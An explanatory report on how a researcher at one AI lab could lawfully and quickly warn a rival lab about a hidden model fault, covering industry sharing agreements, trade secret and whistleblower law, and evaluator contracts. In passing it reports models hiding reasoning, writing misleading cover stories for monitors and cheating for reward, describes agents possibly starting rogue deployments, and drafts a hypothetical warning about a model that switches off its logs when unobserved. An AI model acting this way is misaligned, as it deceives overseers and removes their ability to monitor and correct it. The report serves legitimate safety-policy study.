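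Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would care about it. A hidden fault that might delay Anthropic's next model by three months would probably qualify, but a small bug would not. Markets react even to vague technical news about AI, as the Bitcoin market did to the encryption findings.

If a researcher at Anthropic tells a friend at OpenAI about such a fault, and the friend uses the information only to test OpenAI's model, there is no insider trading because nobody has traded. But if the friend sells Anthropic shares before the fault is public, both of them may have to explain their conversation to investigators. This is a realistic worry because so many ties between the labs come from job changes. Former Anthropic staff at OpenAI are among the people there most likely to own Anthropic shares, and they are also the people an Anthropic researcher is most likely to call.

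The problem is similar but larger with Google, which invested billions of dollars in Anthropic before the listing. A lawyer approving a warning to Google DeepMind would want to keep it from anyone at Google who makes decisions about that investment.

Companies routinely handle this in other settings. A lawyer asks the recipient to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it, and keeps a list of who knows. The agreement could take minutes if someone had prepared it in advance, but it would slow the warning down inside lab B, because every manager who needed to hear it would have to join the list.

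Google DeepMind's staff have worked under such rules for much longer because its parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. Alphabet earns a great deal from advertising, so a fault in one Gemini model is less likely to be material for it than a comparable fault would be for Anthropic.

### The approved route through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum and its members' experts and lawyers spent a year settling the scope and legal protections of the March 2025 agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members are party to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning sent under the agreement has a big advantage over a phone call, because the lawyers settled many of the hard questions in advance.

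The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column is an assessment of how each would apply to the Friday finding.

| Category | Examples given by the Forum | Does it cover the Friday finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | Probably, since the fault makes the model less safe |
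| Threats | Attackers, their methods and signs of an attack | Only if somebody planted the fault |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, model autonomy | Only if the hidden behaviour involves one of these |

Most of the Forum's examples involve an outsider attacking or misusing a model. If a lab damages its own model by accident, the incident fits the wording of the first category but not its examples, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to approve a warning about it.

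Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as evaluations, safeguards, safety research and incident response. Lab B could certainly test its model for the fault. It should also be allowed to repair the model, because the list includes "safety-specific model development practices". But a repair could also make the model more useful to customers, and lab A's executives might not like having helped with that.

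The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols (Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*). It has also used the agreement to develop material on how models should handle prompts that could serve either research or an attack. In its May brief, the Forum said the exchanges had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. The Forum has an obvious interest in reporting success, and it did not say how many messages were sent or how long they took to arrive. It also gave no example of a company that changed a model because of a warning. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, had found it unclear how the agreement was being used, and the later updates only partly clarify this.

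The labs have used the Forum for at least one live problem. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect adversarial distillation, which is collecting a model's answers in bulk, against its owner's terms, to train a cheaper imitation. Anthropic had caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Pooling the evidence makes sense because each lab sees only the accounts that target its own models.

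Lawyers kept even the labs' conversation about distillation narrow. Meserole told Congress that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach" before they could discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This was in some ways an easy case, because the labs had a common opponent and none of them had to admit a mistake. But a joint plan to shut out certain customers looks much more like an antitrust violation than a bug report does, so the lawyers may be more relaxed about labs discussing a fault in a training method.

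### Can an ordinary researcher start a message?

The Forum has not made this clear in public. It describes its agreement as a way to bring together the teams who build technical solutions, which suggests that researchers take part. It also arranged early notice for "researcher counterparts in other firms" before Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse. Those notices are the closest approved equivalent to the Friday call, but they concerned work a company had already decided to publish, so somebody had presumably cleared it.

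Each company most likely has a few authorised senders, and a researcher has to persuade one of them to send the warning. The Forum stresses that its system protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance, which would be hard if any employee could post to it. If this guess is right, the agreement settles some of the lawyers' questions, but the manager and perhaps the security team must still approve the warning. The researcher would also need to know who the authorised sender is and be able to reach them, even at the weekend.

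The route can also fail at the receiving lab. In its advice on designing such systems, the Forum warns that information fails to reach the people who need it when nobody has a clear duty to receive it or act on it. A friend at lab B could help by finding the right person there and telling them to check for a message sent through the Forum. That would reveal almost nothing and might save several hours.

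Companies outside the Forum can't receive anything this way. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member, and no start-ups are. The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier developers, but a non-member lab that used the same faulty training method would have to learn about the fault some other way.

### Telling a reporter instead

Staff who can't get approval, or don't expect to, can talk to a journalist. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

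The one detail in the story that another lab could use is the researchers' description of advanced models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. A safety team at Google DeepMind could look for the same pattern, but it would have to design its own test, because the story did not identify a training method that caused this behavior or explain how to reproduce it. The sources' other technical complaint was that models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for a higher score, which safety researchers already knew.

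Anonymous sources have good reason to be vague. If 200 people at a company know that an internal model is worrying, but only five know which training method caused the trouble, a source who names the method to a reporter is one of five suspects instead of one of 200. The details most useful to lab B are usually the ones that fewest people know. Having two dozen sources also makes the story more credible but probably less precise. A reporter who wants several of them to confirm each claim will tend to end up with what they all know, which is mostly general worries.

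A newspaper can still be faster than a research paper under a six-month embargo, but it is probably slower than a phone call, because the reporter has to find other sources, check the claims and ask the company to comment. The request for comment also alerts lab A's managers to the leak before lab B can read the story. After a leak, managers often tell fewer people about the next problem, so fewer people are able to warn anyone.

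Press stories are better at putting pressure on executives. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Without the story, the companies might not have said so that week. But an engineer at another lab who read the story and wanted to know exactly what to test would have had to call a friend, who would have needed approval to answer.

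## Does the law protect someone who warns a rival lab?

A researcher who cannot get approval to warn a rival lab might call a friend there anyway. United States and European Union law would probably not protect the caller. It protects people who report certain dangers or violations to officials, lawyers or their own managers, but does not list competitors as permitted recipients. British law is more flexible and might protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London, though only in a serious case. A caller without protection could be fired and sued for disclosing a trade secret.

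### When a warning gives away a trade secret

A frontier lab's unpublished training method is almost certainly a trade secret. The knowledge that the method goes wrong can also be one, because a rival who learns it can avoid repeating the failed experiments. In the Friday evening example, lab A could therefore claim the method, the hidden behaviour and perhaps the test for that behaviour as trade secrets.

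The U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Someone who has a duty to keep the secret breaks this law by disclosing it without the owner's consent. The researcher at lab A took on that duty by signing an NDA. The law's definition of a violation makes no exception for people who mean well. Lab B can be liable too if it uses information it has reason to know came from a broken promise of secrecy. It would not break this law by finding the fault itself or reading about it in a paper.

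A court can order people to stop disclosing or using the secret, and can award damages for the owner's losses and the recipient's gains. Suppose the call lets lab B abandon a faulty training run early and save $20 million. Lab A could claim that amount even if it had lost nothing itself. If the court found the disclosure wilful and malicious, it could add up to twice that amount, for a total of $60 million, plus legal fees. A researcher who wanted to prevent an accident and took no money has a good argument that the disclosure was not malicious. Judges also consider the public interest before they issue orders, and might hesitate to stop lab B from repairing a dangerous model.

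Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which would be harder if the person gave a safety warning than if they sold files.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies have sued over secrets when people changed jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because it contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct. Apple's suit against OpenAI also concerns recruitment.

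A company that receives a rival's files can lose a lot of money. Waymo accused an engineer of taking thousands of files to a start-up that Uber then bought, and in 2018 Uber settled by giving Waymo's owners shares worth about $245 million.

None of these suits is about a safety warning. Most involve copied files, which leave records on company computers, so a researcher who makes a phone call and copies nothing is a less obvious target. The dismissal of xAI's first complaint suggests that a company needs evidence of what its rival did, not just that its former staff now work there. But lab B's engineers might create that evidence by testing their model for an obscure fault an hour after the call. A suspicious lawyer at lab A would think a call to a former teammate who recently joined a competitor looked much like the leaks in these cases.

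### Immunity for telling an official or a lawyer

The federal trade secrets law gives a person immunity from liability under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, according to the text in govinfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*. The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", a condition quoted in Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*. The plain-English summary in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Exceptions to Prohibitions, 18 U.S.C. § 1833* joins these conditions with "or" instead of the statute's "and", which makes the immunity sound wider than it is.

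A friend at lab B is not a government official and usually not an attorney. The law covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", so a lawyer might argue, at a stretch, that the friend was a go-between who would alert the government. That argument fails if the researcher mainly wanted lab B to test its model. Even a call to an official may not qualify, because a training method that produces a hidden fault doesn't necessarily break any law.

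*Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes, 2018) describes a manager who sued a former employer for discrimination. The employer responded by accusing the manager of passing trade secrets to an attorney, and the court held that the act's immunity applied. A researcher who suspects a violation of the law can therefore take the facts to their own lawyer. But the immunity only blocks claims under trade secret law, and a lab could still fire the researcher.

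### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, restricts retaliation. It took effect in January 2026, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the state as still deciding how to implement it. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, and its scope depends on their role. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law's requirements. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The researcher in the Friday example would probably count as a covered employee, but a pretraining engineer who found the same fault might not.

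San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that early drafts of the law protected more people and that the final text leaves out many job roles and circumstances. The risk a whistleblower reports must also meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) adds that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A hidden behaviour that made a model delete customers' files might fall well short of this.

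The text reprinted by FindLaw allows disclosure to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue. "Another covered employee" almost certainly means a colleague at the same company. Read very literally, it could include a safety researcher at a rival lab, whose job is also to manage such risks, but nobody there has authority to correct a danger from the activities of the employee's own company.

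New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists protections for employees who report safety concerns, but a wiki is weak evidence of what a statute contains. New York's general labour law is a safer basis for a claim. It protects current and former employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states for this reason. But the law wouldn't cover a call to lab B, because a competitor is not a public body.

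Illinois also has a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are mainly the company's duties.

### The EU rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models and enforce their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered reports of AI Act breaches since the same day, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

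According to the guide by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the EU whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation only if their contracts are under EU law. That would exclude most researchers in London and San Francisco. Covered researchers may report through their company's internal channel or to an authority such as the AI Office. The directive also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. A private call to a rival lab is not a public disclosure, so a researcher in Paris might have more protection for going public about such a danger than for warning the rival.

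### British law

DeepMind's London staff come under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect whistleblowers. They may report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to involve a crime. A confidentiality agreement can't legally prevent a protected disclosure. The usual recipients are the employer, a legal adviser and the regulators on an official list, but the Act might also protect a warning to a rival lab in two ways.

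A worker may report a danger to a person or company other than their employer if the danger is mainly that party's legal responsibility. A DeepMind researcher who thought that OpenAI's model was likely to hurt people could argue that OpenAI was responsible and so could be told. The argument is quite good if the call is about OpenAI's model, but it gets weaker the more the researcher talks about a fault in DeepMind's own model. The researcher's belief also has to be reasonable, and they may only be guessing that OpenAI uses the same method.

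A worker may also report an exceptionally serious failure to almost anyone, if that is reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must believe the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. An employment tribunal has to consider who received the information, and might ask why the researcher chose a competitor over a government office. A researcher with a job offer from the rival lab would also have trouble showing that they were not acting for personal gain.

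It is hard to predict whether a British tribunal would consider a rival AI lab a reasonable recipient of a warning, because Parliament wrote these rules long before the question arose. The tribunal could award compensation to a researcher DeepMind had fired, but it could not stop Google from bringing a trade secrets claim in California.

### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers in the private sector. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave it the best chance of a vote, though any AI proposal in that bill faced slim odds by September. A broader draft,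 the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

Grassley's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect someone who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. That threshold is much lower than California's, and the danger wouldn't have to be illegal. The bill also covers an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. LegisLetter lists the recipients of these reports as Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The version for the defence bill adds contractors but not competitors.

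The table gives each law's position in December 2026, except that the last date for the bill is June.

| Law and present state | Who may speak | About what | To whom | Is a direct warning to a rival covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secrets immunity, in force | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | Officials and attorneys, in confidence | No |
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees with California contracts; only some for risks that break no law | Violations of the law, or catastrophic risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | No |
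| New York labour law, in force; RAISE Act due in January 2027 | Current and former employees, under the labour law | Violations of law, or substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | No |
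| UK Employment Rights Act, in force | Workers, including DeepMind's London staff | Crimes, broken legal duties, dangers to health or safety and some other wrongs | Employer, legal adviser, listed regulators, others in limited cases | Possibly |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in committee in June 2026 | AI workers | Substantial and specific dangers, security lapses, violations | Congress, Justice Department, own boss | No |

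### "A Right to Warn"

Researchers themselves have not asked for a right to tell competitors. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

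1. Companies should not use non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They should support open criticism and let staff take concerns to those same recipients or to the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
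4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers accepted that staff should try a good anonymous channel before going public, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to stay free to tell the public. An independent organisation would presumably be an evaluator or a research institute, since a company that sells a competing model isn't independent in any useful sense. The channel in the second principle could still help with the Friday finding if that organisation alerted lab B, but the signers did not ask for this in their letter.

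### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. Under SEC rules, no company, public or private, may stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process.

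The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how seriously it took the complaint. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that August to ask about the agreements, and introduced the whistleblower bill the following May. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a later statement from Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had backed the bill and argued that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discouraged people from talking to the government.

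Securities law matters more to safety researchers now that Anthropic is a listed company. Its staff, like Google's, may report suspected fraud on shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If Anthropic misled investors about a serious fault in a model, the law could protect an employee who told the SEC, but it wouldn't protect one who told OpenAI.

### The OpenAI firings

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni comes closest to a real test, although they had allegedly been in touch with safety groups, not a competitor. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had hired to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, *The White House wants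 AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a letter by 20 House Democrats, who called the three "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

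Even if they had given Greenblatt a serious warning, California's law would not clearly have protected them, because Redwood Research is not a government body and Greenblatt had no authority inside OpenAI. A warning to a friend at Anthropic would be even harder to defend in court. The phone checks also suggest that people can't count on private calls staying secret.

The Democrats' letter also gives an example of the safest kind of disclosure, a warning to one's own employer. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Most of these laws would protect employees who gave a warning like this, but none of them requires the executives to act on it.

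Proving retaliation is also hard. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a risky product. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. A researcher who warned lab B would have the same problem if lab A waited a month and then found fault with their work.

### Three ways to pass on the Friday finding

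Telling the friend everything gives lab B the best chance of finding the fault that night. It is also the clearest breach, because it reveals the method, the behaviour and the test. A researcher in California has no good defence under whistleblower law. One in London could argue that the danger was exceptionally serious, and would have a better case if DeepMind's managers had already heard about it and ignored it.

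The researcher could instead say only, "Check anything you've trained with this method." If the method is already public, the only secret this reveals is that lab A has reason to worry about it. Lab A would find it harder to prove that so little information had caused a large loss, and a jury might sympathize with the researcher, so any damages would probably be lower. But the remark could still break the NDA, and in the United States the researcher would have no more protection from dismissal than someone who gave every detail. With so little information, lab B might also spend days looking for the wrong thing.

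Telling a government office is much safer for the researcher. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it should count as a federal authority under California's law. The researcher would still need reasonable cause to believe that the fault posed a catastrophic risk or that lab A had broken the law. It would be wise to report any suspected violation along with the danger, because immunity from trade secret claims depends on reporting a suspected violation.

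The official then has to get the warning to lab B. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI might tell lab B only in general terms to check a certain kind of training. It could also press lab A to warn lab B itself. Going to the AI Office would probably take far longer. The office aims to give whistleblowers feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

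### The case for secrecy

Employers have good reasons to limit what staff can tell a rival. One is that spies target AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Free Press Journal reported that the OpenAI firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A lab that can't control where its information goes may also stop sharing it with outside evaluators or most of its own safety staff.

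A warning can also help people misuse a model. An attacker might use the test for the Friday fault to learn exactly how to trigger the hidden behaviour, and lab A's customers would be exposed until the lab had a fix. Lab B might protect the information carefully, but a researcher's personal phone is not a secure place to keep it.

Some employees would also misjudge what counts as an emergency. If 300 people at a lab know sensitive information, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that a rival must hear it, the lab should expect three mistaken disclosures a year, with about a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Both useful and mistaken warnings become more likely when more people can give them. Employees who wanted to take secrets to a new job could also abuse a right to warn competitors by claiming a safety reason.

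Supporters of wider protection reply that staff often see a danger first, and that a company with a product to launch is a poor judge of whether to report the danger. Koch and two co-authors, including Alex Turner, argue that under voluntary arrangements a company shares only what it wants to. The Hugging Face case supports their argument only weakly, because OpenAI's delay came mostly from confusion rather than concealment.

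The employers' arguments are strongest against a call that gives a competitor every detail, and much weaker against a confidential report to a federal official, who already has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. Yet federal law still does not clearly protect an employee who makes such a report about a danger that is serious but neither illegal nor catastrophic.

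## What would let a researcher warn another lab within hours?

Lab A could have avoided most of the delay on the Friday evening by deciding months earlier which dangers its staff may describe to a rival, who at the rival lab will take the call and what a warning should contain, and by writing the permission into employment contracts. None of this needs a new law. Outside evaluators who work with several labs could also pass on warnings, but their current agreements give them little freedom to do so.

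### Deciding in advance what staff may say

Each lab's lawyers would write a list of dangers that any safety researcher may report to other labs without seeking approval each time. The list could start from the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which already covers weaknesses in models, though most of its examples involve attackers. Adding an example such as "a harmful behaviour that arises by accident in training and that standard tests miss" would settle whether the Friday finding qualifies. The researcher would still need a colleague to confirm the fault and a manager on duty to send the warning.

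This would remove most of the wait. In the earlier example, five reviewers who answered one after another took 30 hours on average. If the colleague and the manager each take an hour on average, the researcher waits about two hours, with a 2% chance of waiting more than six.

Making warnings easier to send would also produce more false ones. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that vague sharing schemes can burden members with "low-value noise". If six labs each sent the others three mistaken warnings a year, the rate in the earlier example of 300 employees, each lab would receive 15 a year. If the confirming colleague caught 80% of the mistakes, that would fall to three.

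If a check costs lab B $50,000 and missing a real fault costs $20 million, lab B can afford three false alarms a year, and the check is worth running even when only one warning in 400 is real. But people stop paying attention after enough false alarms, so it is worth waiting an hour for the colleague's confirmation.

The Forum also points out that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if researchers are expected to have already found the cause. Researchers sending an urgent warning should therefore be allowed to say that they don't know the cause.

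### Someone who answers at any hour

Each lab would also name a duty contact, a senior safety employee who can send and receive warnings and can pause a training run or wake someone who can. Seven people could share the job by taking a week each. OpenAI already has on-call staff who respond to alarms about its own agents, so this should add little work. The Forum thinks organisations respond better to incidents if they have already tested their procedures and know the relevant outsiders.

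An impostor with a cloned voice might pose as lab A's duty contact to make lab B stop a valuable training run, or pose as lab B's to get secrets out of lab A. The labs could exchange phone numbers and encryption keys in person, and whoever receives a warning could always call back on the number they already have, which takes a few minutes. Calling back doesn't help if the impostor has stolen the right phone, so lab B should at first take only steps it can easily reverse, such as a pause or a test. A friend at lab A can also confirm that the duty contact is who they claim to be.

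Duty contacts will change jobs, so the phone number should belong to the role rather than to a person. It would then still work after a reorganisation like the ones at OpenAI in 2026. Monthly test calls would reveal a number that had stopped working.

Regular calls between rivals could also lead to job offers or talk about release dates. Recruiting is harder to prevent, because an agreement between the labs not to hire one another's contacts could break antitrust law. Each lab would have to forbid its own contacts to recruit over the channel. To guard against collusion, contacts could use a fixed form with no space for release plans, and a competition lawyer could read the log every month. This review wouldn't delay any messages, because the lawyer would read them after they were sent.

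### Permission in the employment contract

A lab could add a sentence like this to its contracts: "No agreement with the company stops an employee from giving a listed recipient the information needed to recognise a serious AI danger and test for it." The recipients might be the other labs' duty contacts, a government office such as CAISI and an outside evaluator. The sentence should also cover former employees, for anything they learned while they worked there.

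A contract clause allowing researchers to warn other labs would help where whistleblower laws do not. Under US trade secrets law, the clause would count as the owner's advance consent to the disclosure. A lab would also find it harder to justify firing someone for doing what their contract allowed. But the clause can't waive export rules, insider trading law or another company's rights over its own secrets.

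The clause could also prevent blanket orders to stay silent. In the earlier example of 20 people with friends at lab B, a 70% chance of such an order left lab B with a 26% chance of hearing the warning. If the contract cut the chance of an order to 20%, lab B's chance of hearing the warning would rise to 70%. Labs would presumably keep a few exceptions for findings like the encryption weaknesses, where even a hint might help an attacker.

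Executives will worry most about losing commercial secrets. An employee who hoped to work for lab B could describe a valuable training method and call it a danger. The lab could reduce this risk by excluding anyone applying for a job with the recipient, and by requiring the researcher to copy every warning to its security team. Having to send that copy would probably deter thieves, but it would also deter some honest employees whose managers had already told them to drop the subject. An evaluator could therefore hold the copy for two days before passing it to the lab.

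A lab that adopted the clause alone would help its rivals and get nothing back. It could limit the clause to warning labs that have also adopted it, which would give the others a reason to join. Von Hippel found a similar pattern among steel engineers, who helped people who would help them in return. A lab that believes it is far ahead may still refuse, and probably only customers, regulators or its own staff could persuade it.

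### A message for the Friday evening

A short message can describe the danger and a test for it without explaining the training method. Here is a draft for the Friday case, with an invented fault:

> This is an urgent safety warning from lab A, sent on Friday at 9.40 p.m., about a model weakness that two of us have confirmed. One of our models sometimes switches off activity logs when it is told that nobody will review the work. It did this in 9 of 50 trials, and the usual safety tests do not show it. We don't know the full cause, but models at other labs may do the same. You can check yours by giving it 50 ordinary coding tasks in a sandbox, saying in each that nobody will review the result, and seeing whether the logs stay on. Until you have checked, please keep it away from systems where it can change its own logs. Please share this only with people who need it for the check, and do not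 trade on it. To confirm that this warning is genuine, please ring our duty contact on the number you already have.

Lab B can run the test itself, so it doesn't have to take much of this on trust. If its model has the fault and misbehaves as often as lab A's, 20 trials would miss it only about 2% of the time (0.82²⁰). If the model switches off its logs in only one task out of 50, all 50 trials would look normal 36% of the time. Lab B might want to run 150 trials instead, which cuts the chance of missing the fault to about 5%.

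| Left out | Why | What lab B loses |
|---|---|---|
| The training method | It is probably a trade secret | It has to test every recent model, since it can't tell which are most at risk |
| Training data and settings | They would help lab B to copy lab A's work | It can find the fault but may not be able to repair it |
| How lab A found the fault | This could reveal unpublished safety tests | It may miss related faults |
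| The model's name and release date | They could affect share prices and raise antitrust questions | Very little |
| Whether lab A will delay a release | Discussing this could look like collusion | Very little |

The most serious loss is the method. Without it, Lab B could still keep a faulty model away from important systems that night, but its next model might have the same fault. The two labs' lawyers could discuss the method on Monday, when a few days' delay would matter less.

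Lab B's engineers might also guess the method from the behaviour, but that would take some skill, and they would learn less than from an ordinary conversation between friends. An attacker who read the message could learn how to trigger the fault, so Lab A should send it over an encrypted channel and not through a personal phone.

### Could an evaluator pass on the warning?

Four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already given the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged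 that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to stop.

An evaluator with this sort of access may be able to see that two labs have the same problem, while a researcher at one of them can usually only guess. It also has no competing product to sell. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. Its technical staff include Joe Benton, who came from Anthropic's safety team, so it has personal as well as official ties.

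But under METR's agreements for the report, the companies kept control of their secrets. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Companies could ask METR to remove or anonymise facts. They could also quit without a public announcement any time before approving the release of their information. They could not veto the published report, and received a draft a week early for notice only. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but something like the Friday finding would have stayed secret until lab A approved its release. METR's summary of the terms includes no exception for an urgent warning to another participant.

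Secrecy within METR makes it harder to connect problems at two labs. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". One group could therefore find a fault in lab A's model while colleagues tested lab B's without knowing to look for the same fault. METR tells its staff not to comment on labs using non-public information, and warns that even confirming a lack of access reveals something. A phone call urging lab B to run a particular test would reveal much more. These rules are sensible for an organisation that depends on companies' trust, but they would stop the Friday warning.

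The published report covered the month to 16 March and came out in May, at least six weeks later, which would have been too slow for an emergency. Some of METR's other work brings its staff closer to daily events. Its *Updates* page lists three-week tests of the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and at OpenAI, published in October with Redwood Research. Both tests found new weaknesses, and METR was well placed to notice any that the two companies shared. An Anthropic employee had proposed Anthropic's test, which suggests that one person with the right contact can sometimes bring in an evaluator.

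A new term in METR's contracts could solve much of the problem. Under it, if METR confirmed a serious danger at lab A that might affect other labs, it would tell lab A and give it four hours to warn them. After that, METR could send a message like the Friday draft without naming lab A. A small group within METR would need permission to compare findings from different labs.

Labs might respond by showing METR less. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and a reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A lab could also decline to sign the new term. But each participating lab would receive warnings about faults found at the others, without giving away any training method. Anonymity would be limited, because with four participants lab B would know that the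 fault came from one of the other three.

METR also attracts attackers because it holds several companies' secrets. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Short warnings would add little to the secrets it already keeps.

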